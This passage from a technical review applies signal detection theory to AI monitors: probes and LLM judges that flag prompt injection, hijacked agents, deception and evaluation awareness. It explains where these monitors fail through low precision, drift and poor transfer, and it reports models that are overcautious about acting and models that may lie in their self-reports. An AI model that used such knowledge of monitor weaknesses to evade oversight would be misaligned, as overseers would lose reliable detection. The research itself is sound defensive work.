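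For a probe with a d' of 3 (an AUROC of 0.983), a base rate of 0.1% and equal costs, β is 999, ln β is 6.9 and c is 2.3, which is a very strict threshold. The table shows the results for a million inputs, of which 1,000 are cases.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | c | Cases caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 211 | 72 | 75% |
| 100 | 0.8 | 768 | 11,700 | 6% |
| 999 | 0.0 | 933 | 66,700 | 1.4% |

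If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best threshold for a probe with an AUROC of 0.983 catches only 21% of cases. It makes 861 errors (789 misses and 72 false alarms), 14% fewer than the 1,000 made by a system that never flags anything. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold catches 77% of cases and cuts the weighted error total by 65% relative to never flagging, even though 94% of its flags are wrong. Low precision can therefore result from a well-chosen threshold.

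The usual ways of setting a threshold imply a judgement about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Maximising Youden's J puts the threshold at c = 0, which is right only if a miss is N times as bad as a false alarm, where N is the number of non-cases per case. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold more deliberately, giving the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts a weight of 50 and the miss rate a weight of 5 on their validation data, which makes β equal to 10. This would treat a miss as about 100 times as bad as a false alarm if 0.1% of prompts were attacks, and about 10 times as bad if 1% were.

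A default threshold of 0.5 on a probe's predicted probability also has a base rate built in, which is the share of cases in the training data. For the GLM-5.2 probe of Dong, Liu and colleagues, that share was 16.3%. If the probe's probabilities were accurate for that mix, an input with a probability of 0.5 would have a likelihood ratio of 5.1. In traffic with a base rate of 0.1%, the same input would have about a 0.5% chance of being a case.

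The formula for c assumes equal spreads, and without them a stricter threshold doesn't always make flags more reliable. At a base rate of 1%, the *AgentDecept* probe would have a precision of 16% at its 1% false-alarm target, 22% at 2% and 17% at 5%. Tightening the target from 2% to 1% loses two thirds of the detected cases without improving precision, because flagged cases fall by a larger proportion than flagged non-cases. The exact figures are uncertain because there are only 37 cases and false alarms are counted per turn instead of per run.

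### An audit of detectors for hijacked agents

Abbasi and colleagues studied how precision changes when attacks are rare. Their detectors use the record of an agent's tool calls rather than its activations, but precision is calculated the same way. They found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets in eleven published evaluations of such detectors, none of which varied that share.

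The classifier that failed to transfer to AgentDojo had an AUROC of 0.879 on AgentDrift, where it flagged 77.1% of hijacked runs and 19.2% of the others. The test set contained 831 hijacked runs and 825 others, so about 80% of the alerts were correct. If only 2% of runs were hijacked, an analyst would receive 203 alerts per 1,000 runs, and 7.6% of them would be correct, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. If 0.1% of runs were hijacked, 0.4% of alerts would be correct.

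Moving the threshold would not solve this, because the detector lacks sensitivity. Its AUROC of 0.879 corresponds to a d' of about 1.65. Suppose the scores for hijacked and clean runs have equal spreads, misses and false alarms are equally bad, and the attack rate is 2%. At the best threshold, 64% of flags would then be right, but the detector would catch only 6% of hijacked runs.

Precision also depends on the mix of non-cases. The detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of the benchmark's hard negatives, which are harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. Hard negatives made up 27% of the non-cases in the test set. At the same 2% attack rate, precision would be 0.117 if none of the non-cases were hard negatives and 0.039 if all of them were. An operator therefore needs a false-alarm rate for each kind of harmless traffic and an estimate of how common each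 kind is. If the false-alarm rate drifts after a model update, as it did in Shire and Kim's tests, the posterior odds change in proportion.

Detectors with nearly the same AUROC can differ just as much. With AlignmentCheck, a released prompt, a language model judges whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. On AgentDojo, its AUROC was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5, and both versions caught about 89% of hijacked runs. But Llama flagged 17.3% of harmless runs and Claude flagged 3.8%, so at a 2% attack rate, precision would be 0.096 with Llama and 0.320 with Claude. Claude's low false-positive rate did not carry over to AgentDrift, where it flagged 31.3% of non-cases and its precision would be 0.054 at the same 2% rate.

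A classifier that raises no false alarms on a test set can still have low precision when cases are rare. One that read the full text of each run flagged none of the 825 non-cases in AgentDrift, which gives a precision of 1.000 at any base rate. But the 95% upper limit on its false-alarm rate is 0.4%, so its precision could be as low as 0.77 at a 2% attack rate and about 0.15 at 0.1%. Abbasi and colleagues also found that this classifier had largely learned the templates that generated the benchmark.

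### Low precision from a loose threshold

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) is a case where the threshold matters more than sensitivity. The benchmark tests whether a monitor can predict an agent's later unethical actions from its early, innocent-looking steps. Most of the monitors are language models prompted to rate how suspicious the steps are.

The paper reports the miss rate and the precision at a base rate of 8%, roughly the share of malicious queries in collections of real user prompts. It describes this figure as only a stand-in for how often models misbehave. Readers can calculate the false-alarm rate from the precision, the base rate and the hit rate (one minus the miss rate). They can then use the hit and false-alarm rates to calculate d', c and the precision at any other base rate.

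| Monitor | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c | Precision at 8% | Precision at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 86% | 14% | 2.2 | 0.0 | 35% | 0.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 38% | 0.4% | 2.4 | +1.5 | 90% | 9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 73% | 0.8% | 3.0 | +0.9 | 89% | 9% |

Gemma and GPT-OSS distinguish the two kinds of trajectory about equally well. Gemma's loose threshold makes its flags much less reliable than GPT-OSS's, whose strict threshold misses more than half of the cases. Only Qwen distinguishes the trajectories clearly better than these two.

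*PreAct-Bench* calls a monitor informative if it misses at most 25% of cases and has a precision of at least 70%, and reports that no monitor qualified. Qwen came close, missing 26.8%. If the scores for cases and non-cases are equally spread, a slightly lower threshold would let it catch 76% of cases with a precision of about 87%, meeting both limits. At a base rate of 0.1%, though, more than nine in ten of its flags would be wrong.

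The benchmark also includes a linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B, but the paper gives only its average F1 score, 0.774. A probe with that F1 on balanced classes could have any precision from 13% to 100% at a base rate of 8%, so readers can't tell whether its flags would be useful.

### Scoring every step of an episode

A monitor for agents often scores every step and raises an alert if any step exceeds the threshold. If steps were independent, a monitor that flags 1% of honest steps would raise at least one false alarm in 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39% of honest 50-step episodes. Suppose 1% of episodes are cases and the monitor catches 95% of them. About half of the alerts would be correct if the false-alarm rate were 1% per episode, but only 2.4% would be correct if it were 1% per step. Readers therefore need to know whether a published rate is per step or per episode, for example when Hollinsworth and colleagues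 compare FIBS probes by the share of an agent's steps each probe flags at a 1% false-positive rate.

Steps in the same episode are rarely independent. The false alarm rate per episode could be anywhere from 1%, if the probe flagged either all 50 steps or none, to 50%, if no honest episode had more than one false alarm. False alarms in *AgentDecept* seemed to cluster in a few runs, so the 39% that assumes independence is probably too pessimistic for probes like the one used there. The only way to find the actual rate is to count the honest episodes with at least one flag.

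*Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) deals with the same problem in image generators, where a detector checks each stage of producing an image. One remedy is to divide the permitted false-positive rate by the number of checks, so a 1% rate over 50 steps allows 0.02% per step. This works however the steps depend on each other, but it is stricter than necessary when they tend to agree. Another remedy is to record the highest score in each of many honest episodes and set the threshold so that 1% of those maxima exceed it, which accounts for the dependence between steps.

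*E-valuator* (2025) applies the second remedy to language-model agents whose runs vary in length. It also allows for the chance that the calibration runs were unrepresentative. For example, to keep the overall false-alarm rate below 5%, a developer could aim for 4% and accept a 1% risk that the calibration misses this target.

Either remedy lowers the hit rate. With a d' of 3, a threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate per step catches a lie that affects only one step 75% of the time, while a threshold set for 0.02% catches it 30% of the time. If the lie raised the scores of ten independent steps by the same amount, the stricter threshold would catch it 97% of the time. A monitor of long episodes can therefore use a strict threshold without missing many lies if deception raises scores over many steps, but not if it raises them only briefly.

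### Estimating how common deception or evaluation awareness is

Researchers also use probes to estimate how often models lie or recognise tests. The flagged share, q, is a poor estimate because it includes false alarms and leaves out misses. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, by solving the earlier equation for the flagged share for π:

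π = (q − FA) / (H − FA)

Suppose a deception probe flags 94% of deceptive replies and 2% of honest ones, and in a set of 10,000 replies it flags 300. The raw rate of deception is 3%, but the rate corrected for the probe's errors is (3% − 2%) / (94% − 2%), or about 1.1%. About two thirds of the flags are false alarms.

The correction increases the uncertainty. If the hit rate comes from 200 known lies and the false-alarm rate from 1,000 honest replies, the 95% interval for the corrected rate runs from about 0.1% to 2.1%. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, so scoring a million replies instead of 10,000 would hardly narrow the interval. Narrowing it to ±0.2 percentage points would take about 22,000 honest replies for calibration. If the false-alarm rate on live replies were 3% instead of 2%, the estimate would be zero.

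The denominator is Youden's J, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when J is small. When q is below the false-alarm rate, the formula gives a negative number, which researchers usually replace with zero. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) studied the same correction for antibody tests. In its simulations, replacing negative numbers with zero made estimates too high on average when cases were rare. At a true rate of 1% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 90% to 91% of the time.

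A bootstrap can include the uncertainty in both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate in the result. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used one to estimate how often different reviewers of a paper made similar points. Each of the 10,000 rounds resampled the papers, redrew the two rates from their sampling distributions, and reapplied the formula. The classifier had made 3 false alarms on 94 non-cases, a rate of 3.2% with an exact interval of roughly 0.7% to 9%. An apparent rate of 10% could therefore correspond to a true rate from about 1% to 11%, even before allowing for other errors.

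A lack of flags is weak evidence that nothing happened. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language-model judge that caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns in an agent's conversations and flagged nothing in one batch. No correction can recover the true rate from zero flags. According to the paper, the hit rate and the flagged share must also use the same unit, such as turns or whole conversations.

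Hit and false-alarm rates for evaluation awareness can transfer poorly between datasets. The probe of Nguyen and colleagues flagged 37%, 81%, 94% and 100% of the prompts in four deception benchmarks. Correcting these shares with the rates estimated earlier for the SAD prompts, 74% hits and 26% false alarms, gives 23%, 115%, 142% and 154%. The last three are impossible, so at least one of the two rates must be different on those benchmarks. The 23% isn't trustworthy either, since it relies on the same two rates.

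If reviewers can recognise a case by reading it, they can use a better method that doesn't need the false-alarm rate. They check every flagged input, count the true cases and divide by the hit rate. If they found 102 lies among the 300 flagged replies, the estimate would be 102 / 0.94, or 109 lies in 10,000. The interval would be about 0.9% to 1.3%, a fifth as wide as the one from the correction. This method still works only if the hit rate holds on live traffic.

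### When low precision is acceptable

Whether low precision is acceptable depends on what the operator does with a flag. At a base rate of 0.1%, the probe with a 94% hit rate flags about 2,100 of 100,000 inputs and finds 94 cases. If a person spent five minutes reviewing each flag, finding each case would take nearly two hours, which might be worthwhile for attacks that can empty a bank account. If each flag suspended the user's account, the same probe would wrongly suspend about 2,000 people.

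Operators can also raise the base rate by checking only high-risk cases. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) recommends this for fake video and voice calls, for example by requiring a callback before a large transfer. In its hypothetical example, a defence that catches 90% of attacks and falsely flags 1% of genuine calls has a precision of 47.6% if 1% of calls are attacks and 8.3% if 0.1% are. The same approach could work for prompt injection. If 90% of injections came from 5% of tool outputs, such as emails from strangers, the base rate in those outputs would be 1.8% instead of 0.1%. The probe's precision would rise from 4.5% to 46%, provided its false-alarm rate stayed at 2%, but the operator would miss the 10% of injections that came from other outputs.

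The most common solution is to send flagged inputs to a second, more resource-intensive check. If the two checks make independent errors, their likelihood ratios multiply. *Agentic Security* (2026) gives an example with a base rate of 5%, a first check with a 90% hit rate and a 30% false-alarm rate, and a second with rates of 85% and 10%. Adding the second check raises precision from 0.14 to 0.57 but lowers the hit rate from 90% to 77%.

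At a base rate of 0.1%, the probe in the earlier table flags 2.1% of the traffic. A second check run only on that flagged traffic, with a 90% hit rate and a 1% false alarm rate, would confirm 85 of the 94 detected cases and 20 of the 1,998 false alarms, raising precision from 4.5% to 81%.

The independence assumption is the weak point, because text that misleads the probe, such as a harmless discussion of an attack, may also mislead a language model. If the second check wrongly confirmed 30% of the probe's false alarms instead of 1%, precision would be only 12%. *Agentic Security* warns that two prompts to the same model tend to fail on the same inputs and so don't count as two independent checks. An evaluator should therefore measure the second check's false-alarm rate on inputs that the probe has already flagged, not on ordinary traffic.

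Requiring both flags raises precision but lowers the hit rate. The opposite policy runs the second check on inputs the first did not flag, and accepts a flag from either. In one test in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026), this raised the hit rate from 88% to 92% and the false-alarm rate from 2.6% to 4.3%. At a base rate of 1%, precision would fall from 26% to 18%. The second check also had to process 58% of requests, so this policy saves much less money.

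Kramár and colleagues combine a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash by using two thresholds. The system uses the probe's classification when the score is very low or very high, and sends inputs with scores in between to the language model. This combination had a slightly lower weighted error than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars overlap. The language model doesn't check inputs above the upper threshold, so for a rare target that threshold has to be high enough to give acceptable precision by itself.

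Low precision does less harm when a false alarm leads only to a more careful decision. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) simulates this in training. A probe flags possible lies, a reliable but expensive labeller judges the flagged responses, and a cheap labeller judges the rest. Honest responses earn the same reward whether or not the probe flags them, so a false alarm only takes up the expensive labeller's time. The researchers could therefore set the threshold to catch 99% of lies. But when the probe's training data didn't match the responses it had to judge, the false-alarm rate rose so high that the expensive labeller had to review an impractical number of honest responses.

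## Comparing a probe with the model's own answer

An operator could also ask the model whether a tool output contains an injection or whether a conversation is a test. Researchers often find that a probe does much better than the model's answers, and conclude that the model has information that its answers don't reflect. For example, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, trained probes that detected a planted error in a chain of arithmetic with an AUROC above 0.98, while none of their uncertainty measures from the models' output exceeded 0.70. But those measures aren't estimates of whether an earlier step is wrong, which is what the probes detect. Even when the model is asked the same question that the probe is trained on, the comparison can be unfair, because the probe gives a graded score and the model gives only a yes or a no.

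### A yes-or-no answer against a graded score

A yes-or-no answer gives one operating point, so its AUROC equals its balanced accuracy, (H + 1 − FA) / 2, where H is the hit rate and FA is the false-alarm rate. Suppose a probe's score and a model's answer both depend on the same number, which separates cases from non-cases with a d' of 2. The probe's AUROC is 0.92. If the model answers "yes" whenever the number is above the midpoint between the two distributions' means, its balanced accuracy is 0.84. If its threshold is three standard deviations below the midpoint, it answers "yes" to almost everything and its balanced accuracy is 0.51. The probe looks more informative in both cases, although it has no extra information.

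For a question with two possible answers, the number behind the answer is the *margin*:

m = log P("Yes") − log P("No")

A model that has to pick the likelier word says "yes" whenever m is above 0. Nobody chose that threshold, and it may suit the question badly. The margin itself is graded, so it gives a whole ROC curve, as a probe's score does. A fair comparison therefore has three steps:

1. Calculate the balanced accuracy of the text answers.
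2. Calculate the AUROC of the margin on the same inputs.
3. Calculate the AUROC of the probe on the same inputs.

The gap between the model's written answer and the margin comes from the threshold. Only a gap between the margin and the probe suggests that the activations contain information the answer doesn't use. Hollinsworth and colleagues already use a margin as their self-report baseline, so the threshold doesn't affect their comparison.

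### A model that always says "yes"

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) made all three measurements. They gave Qwen3 models a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half differed from a valid one by a single edit, such as an added "not". The probes were logistic regressions, tested on logical structures absent from their training data.

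| | 0.6B parameters | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text answer, accuracy | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Margin, AUROC (d') | 0.887 (1.7) | 0.979 (2.9) | 0.980 (2.9) |
| Probe, AUROC (d') | 0.964 (2.5) | 0.989 (3.2) | 0.989 (3.2) |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold on the margin | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The smallest model answered "yes" all 1,200 times, so its text answers have an AUROC of 0.500. Its margins still ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones 89% of the time. Every margin was positive, and the average was 4.6 standard deviations above the threshold. After the loglinear correction, the counts alone give a d' of 0 and a c of −3.1, and they would give the same values for any model that always answers "yes", however sensitive its margin.

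Villuri and colleagues then fitted one number to subtract from every margin, using 29 of the 30 logical structures, and tested it on the remaining one. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%, about the best that two equal-width curves with this AUROC allow. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. It moved the average margin to within 0.01 standard deviations of the threshold and raised accuracy to 82%, while the margin's AUROC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893.

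The 4B model's threshold was already well placed. Most of the gap between its 93.2% accuracy and the probe's 0.989 AUROC comes from comparing two different metrics. The 8B model lost accuracy in another way, because 113 of its replies contained neither "yes" nor "no".

The probe's AUROC was still higher than the margin's, by 0.076 at 0.6B and 0.008 at 8B. Villuri and colleagues call the remaining advantage real but thin. It could still matter to a monitoring system, because with equal-width curves and a 1% false-alarm rate, the 8B margin would catch about 72% of cases and the probe about 82%. However, the 95% interval for the AUROC difference at 8B runs from 0.000 to 0.019, so the true advantage may be close to zero.

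Some of the probe's success also has little to do with logic. A probe on the smallest model still reached an AUROC of 0.817 without the premises in the prompt, probably because many of the edited conclusions were implausible on their own.

### When a new threshold cannot repair the answers

The same study also reports a failure that subtracting a constant didn't fix. When the 4B model had to answer with arbitrary letters, "B" for a conclusion that follows and "A" for one that doesn't, its margin had an AUROC of 0.03 (a d' of −2.7) for one order of the options. Accuracy stayed at about 50% after the subtraction because invalid conclusions nearly always had higher margins than valid ones, and moving the threshold doesn't change that order. Reversing the sign would give an AUROC of 0.97, but a developer would need labelled examples to discover that the sign was wrong.

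A margin can also carry almost no information when a probe detects some. Villuri and colleagues asked the smallest model where an ant would end up after a series of moves on a grid. They designed the wrong answers so that recognising one required following the moves. The model answered "yes" every time. For paths of two or three moves, the margin's AUROC was 0.587 and the probe's was 0.704. For longer paths, the margin's fell to 0.538 and the probe's to 0.581, so even the probe detected very little.

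| Margin AUROC | Probe AUROC | Likely fault | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | About the same | The threshold | A new threshold |
| Near 0.5 | High | The answer doesn't use the information | The probe, or further training |
| Well below 0.5 | High | The answer uses the information in reverse | Labelled examples, a different wording or further training |
| Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | No usable information found | Neither a threshold nor this probe |

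All four rows can produce a model that gives the same answer to everything, so the text alone can't tell them apart.

### Stating a base rate in the prompt

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested more directly whether sensitivity and bias vary independently in models' answers. The study compared six open-weight base models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and their post-trained versions. Post-training turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. Each model judged whether German chat messages, newspaper passages and textbook summaries came from a human or an AI. The margin was the log-probability of "AI" minus that of "human".

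Some prompts stated what share of the texts came from an AI. If signal detection theory describes the judgements, changing the stated share should change c but not d'. Raising it from 20% to 80% moved c in 48 of 72 comparisons, always towards "AI". In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both shares, so c could not move. Across all 72, c changed by 1.19 on average and d' by 0.14. The changes in d' had no consistent direction, but 28 of them were statistically distinguishable from zero, so the separation between c and d' is only approximate.

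Bayes' rule also predicts the size of the shift. Raising the prior from 20% to 80% multiplies the prior odds by 16, so if the margin represents the model's log-odds, every margin should rise by ln 16, or 2.77. On average, the base models' margins rose by only 0.18 to 1.40, while five of the six post-trained models had rises of 3.67 to 10.93. These larger rises are partly due to margins being more extreme in general after post-training. Still, a developer who tells a model that attacks are rare can't assume that its answers will shift by the right amount.

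### What post-training changed

Post-training lowered d' for the models' own answers about authorship by an average of 0.34 (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56), and d' fell on average in all six model families. The average fall was 0.29 when two further wordings of the prompt were included. Probes on the same models separated the texts well, with a median d' of 1.35 for chats, 2.66 for newspaper passages and 3.70 for summaries. A classifier that used only word frequencies did as well or better, so the probe results don't show that the models had special knowledge of authorship.

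Post-training had the opposite effect when the models judged whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes on all six base models ranked essentially every true statement above every false one, which gives a d' of 4.54, the highest this test can measure. The table shows the d' of the models' own margins.

| Model | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
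| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |

Post-training fixed the base models' answers where they had been poor. The values for the Gemma base models are less reliable because these models put only about a fifth to a quarter of their probability on the two answer words. The base models probably made errors because they responded to whether the city and the country belong together and ignored the "not". In both Apertus and OLMo 2, a probe trained on statements without a negation tended to rank false negated statements above true ones.

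### Answers below chance

On authorship, many margins had a negative d'. After post-training, Qwen3 8B had a d' of −1.01 on newspaper passages, so a random AI text got a higher "AI" margin than a random human text only 24% of the time (an AUROC of 0.24). Response bias can't produce a negative d', because a preference for the word "human" lowers every margin equally. An AUROC reliably below 0.5 means the model treats signs of one class as signs of the other.

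Laubrock presents this as a limit on the account of Villuri and colleagues, who attribute most gaps between probes and answers to a misplaced threshold. Their reversed letters are an example of the same limit. Both problems can occur together. In 23 of 36 conditions, Laubrock's models gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, but the order of the margins shows that bias was not the only problem.

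A negative d' can come from a rule that works well on other material. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 correctly labelled authorship judgements about news. The d' of its answers was 2.18 on newspaper passages and 1.39 on textbook summaries, but −0.58 on chats. A probe trained on news in the original base model also ranked the chats the wrong way round, and its scores correlated with the fine-tuned model's answers at 0.68. The model had learned to use differences between human and AI news that are reversed in chat messages. Training a model to report injections in emails could similarly make its reports misleading for another kind of tool output.

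### Refusals under different system prompts

Developers often try to make a model safer by rewriting its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* tests eight kinds of system prompt, such as "refuse unsafe requests" or "answer directly", each at three levels of detail, and applies d' and c to the refusals of 13 models.

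Average c was 0.30 for prompts that emphasised refusing and 0.55 for prompts that emphasised answering, and it was lower for the refusing prompts in all 13 models. Average d' varied less, from 2.25 to 2.46 across the kinds of prompt compared. For a model with a d' of 2.37, lowering c from 0.55 to 0.30 would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 81% and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%. More detailed instructions also lowered c, from 0.51 to 0.36, with no significant change in d'.

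These values measure refusals in the model's text and don't include margins. A model that recognises a dangerous request and offers a safe alternative is counted as missing it, which lowers d' and raises c. The labels are also imperfect. A language model sorted the replies into six types of behaviour, and one human rater agreed with it on 69% of a sample of 105.

### Deciding when to act

Dong, Hu and colleagues built a test in which a fixed rule, instead of a person, decides how strong the case for acting is. Each of the 1,880 questions describes a situation and a tool, and asks whether using the tool is wise. A humidifier helps a very dry room and harms a dangerously wet one, so the model must consider the room as well as the tool. The rule scores each action from −3 to +3 by how much closer it brings the situation to normal. The researchers fitted a curve to each model's share of "yes"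 answers at each score. The slope of the curve measures sensitivity, and the score at which it crosses 50% is the criterion.

In tests of 44 open models, sensitivity generally rose with size within a model family, while the criterion depended more on the particular model. Of the 21 models whose criterion could be estimated well, 18 answered "yes" less often than the rule warranted.

Such a model might be cautious about acting, or it might just tend to answer "no" however the question is worded. To separate the two, Dong, Hu and colleagues also asked questions like "Is using the tool a mistake?", where "no" means that the model should act. If the caution is τ and the bias toward "no" is b, the criterion is τ + b with the usual wording and τ − b with the reversed one, so half the sum is τ and half the difference is b. In four of the 16 models they tested this way, nearly all the apparent caution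 was bias toward "no", while the other twelve were still cautious after that bias was removed.

Training could change the criterion with little effect on sensitivity. The researchers steered copies of four models towards acting, then trained the original models to imitate them. Qwen3-8B's criterion moved from +2.33 to −2.11, and sensitivity did not change significantly in any of the four models. Training on correct labels instead raised sensitivity in all four and accuracy by 17 to 24 percentage points, but it also moved the criterion. On other benchmarks, changing only the criterion helped models that had been too cautious and mostly hurt those that had been too ready to act.

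### A baseline for injection, deception and evaluation-awareness probes

Before claiming that a probe finds something the model doesn't report, an evaluator should compare it with the margin. The studies by Villuri and colleagues, Laubrock, and Dong, Hu and colleagues tested logic, authorship, factual truth and the use of tools, mostly on small or medium-sized models, so the size of the gap may be quite different for these three targets. But the comparison needs only one extra question per input:

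1. Ask a question that matches the probe's label, on a copy of the conversation so that it can't affect the model's later actions.
2. Record the log-probabilities of both answers, with the options in both orders and with a reversed wording, and average the margins after giving them the same direction.
3. Check that the two answer words take up a good share of the probability. Laubrock left out of his tests any condition where they had less than 30%.
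4. Compare the AUROCs on the same inputs, with an interval for the difference.
5. Set both thresholds on the same non-cases and compare the hit rates.

The last step can go wrong because a common way to correct a margin assumes that the classes are equally frequent. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) subtracts each answer word's average log-probability over a small labelled set with the same number of examples in each class. About 100 questions were enough, and on one reading task the correction raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 59% to 88%. But if an operator centred the margin on ordinary traffic, where nearly everything is harmless, the model would flag about half of it. The corrections also transferred badly, keeping at least 80% of their benefit in only 10% of cases when moved to another model or another prompt, and in 22% when moved to another dataset.

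If the margin performs as well as the probe, the probe may still be worth using, because it doesn't require asking the model an extra question for each input. The result would only rule out the claim that the probe detects knowledge missing from the model's answers.

For prompt injection, the wording of the question determines what the comparison measures. Gupta and Tembey found that some detectors respond more to failed attacks and others to successful ones. A probe for the presence of an injection needs to be compared with the model's answer to "Does this tool output contain an instruction that the user didn't give?", while a probe for success needs to be compared with its answer to a question about what it will do next.

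For evaluation awareness, the question to the model is whether the conversation is a test. Some companies don't release log-probabilities, so a single answer from their models shows which option the model chose but not by what margin. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) therefore asks several differently worded questions and uses the share of "evaluation" answers as the score. Ten questions give eleven possible scores, which is coarse but enough to draw an ROC curve.

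Deception is the hardest case, because a model that lies about its goal may also lie when asked whether it lied. Its margin could then fall below chance even though it hasn't misread anything. If a probe still ranked the lies correctly, it would be doing what its builders want. To show this, an evaluator needs independent evidence of what the model believes, and a classifier trained on the visible text to compare with the probe. When Villuri and colleagues had a 4B model write its own conclusions, ten simple features of the text, such as length and format, predicted whether a conclusion was correct with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe.

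## Measuring whether confidence and self-reports track the truth

A model asked whether a tool output contains an injection can also report its confidence. An operator who accepts confident answers and reviews the rest needs the confident ones to be right more often. In psychologists' terms, "Is there an injection here?" is a *type-1* question and "Was my decision right?" is a *type-2* question. The measures d' and c describe type-1 decisions. *Type-2 sensitivity* is how well confidence separates a model's correct decisions from its wrong ones. Two models can make the same number of mistakes and still differ in type-2 sensitivity.

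### Two judges with the same d'

Suppose two judges each read 1,000 tool outputs with an injection and 1,000 without. Both flag 84% of the injections and 16% of the harmless outputs, so both have a d' of 2 and a c of 0. After each decision, they say whether they are confident in it.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| d' | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Confident when right | 1,000 of 1,682 (59%) | 1,000 of 1,682 (59%) |
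| Confident when wrong | 46 of 318 (14%) | 114 of 318 (36%) |
| Confident decisions that are right | 96% | 90% |
| meta-d' | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| meta-d' / d' | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The second and third rows are the type-2 hit rate and type-2 false-alarm rate. If the judges rated their confidence on a finer scale, each cut-off would give another pair of rates. These pairs trace the *type-2 ROC*, and the area under it is the type-2 AUROC.

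To express type-2 sensitivity in the units of d', imagine an ideal judge whose confidence depends only on how far the evidence lies from the threshold. *Meta-d'* is the d' that this ideal judge would need to produce the confidence ratings we observe. For a neutral threshold, with m for meta-d' and k for the distance at which the judge becomes confident,

type-2 hit rate = Φ(m/2 − k) / Φ(m/2)

type-2 false-alarm rate = Φ(−m/2 − k) / Φ(−m/2)

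Solving the two equations gives m = 2 for judge A and m = 1 for judge B. Judge A's confidence reflects all the evidence behind its decisions. Judge B's confidence is only as informative as that of an ideal judge with half of B's d'.

The difference matters most when cases are rare. At a base rate of 1%, 5% of either judge's flags are correct. If an operator acts only on confident flags, precision rises to 18% with judge A but to 8% with judge B. These figures assume that each judge is as confident when it flags a case as when it doesn't.

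Subtracting the z-scores of the two type-2 rates gives a different measure, the type-2 d', which is 1.3 for judge A and 0.6 for judge B. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses this measure. It asks models whether they know the answer to a question, then compares how often they say "yes" when they get the question right and when they get it wrong. A type-2 d' shouldn't be compared with an ordinary d', because judge A's type-2 d' is 1.3 and its ordinary d' is 2 even though its confidence is ideal.

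### Why the type-2 AUROC depends on the task

A judge with a high d' makes most of its mistakes on inputs near the threshold, where its confidence is low, so the mistakes are easy to pick out. An ideal judge with a neutral threshold has a type-2 AUROC of 0.66 at a d' of 1, 0.80 at 2 and 0.90 at 3. Judge B, rating confidence on a fine scale, would also get 0.66. The type-2 AUROC therefore can't distinguish a weak judge that uses all its evidence from a better judge that uses only part of its evidence.

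In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) found this confusion in real models. They asked three models to classify sentences as positive or negative, as spoken or written, and as intact or missing a "the", and to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The first task had 20,000 trials, and the other two had 10,000 each.

| Model | Task | d' | meta-d' | Ratio | Type-2 AUROC |
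|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Sentiment | 3.2 | 2.8 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 | Spoken or written | 2.3 | 2.0 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | Missing "the" | 2.8 | 2.4 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Sentiment | 3.2 | 2.3 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Spoken or written | 2.5 | 1.7 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Missing "the" | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Mistral-Medium-2508 | Sentiment | 3.3 | 2.9 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
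| Mistral-Medium-2508 | Spoken or written | 2.3 | 1.8 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Mistral-Medium-2508 | Missing "the" | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

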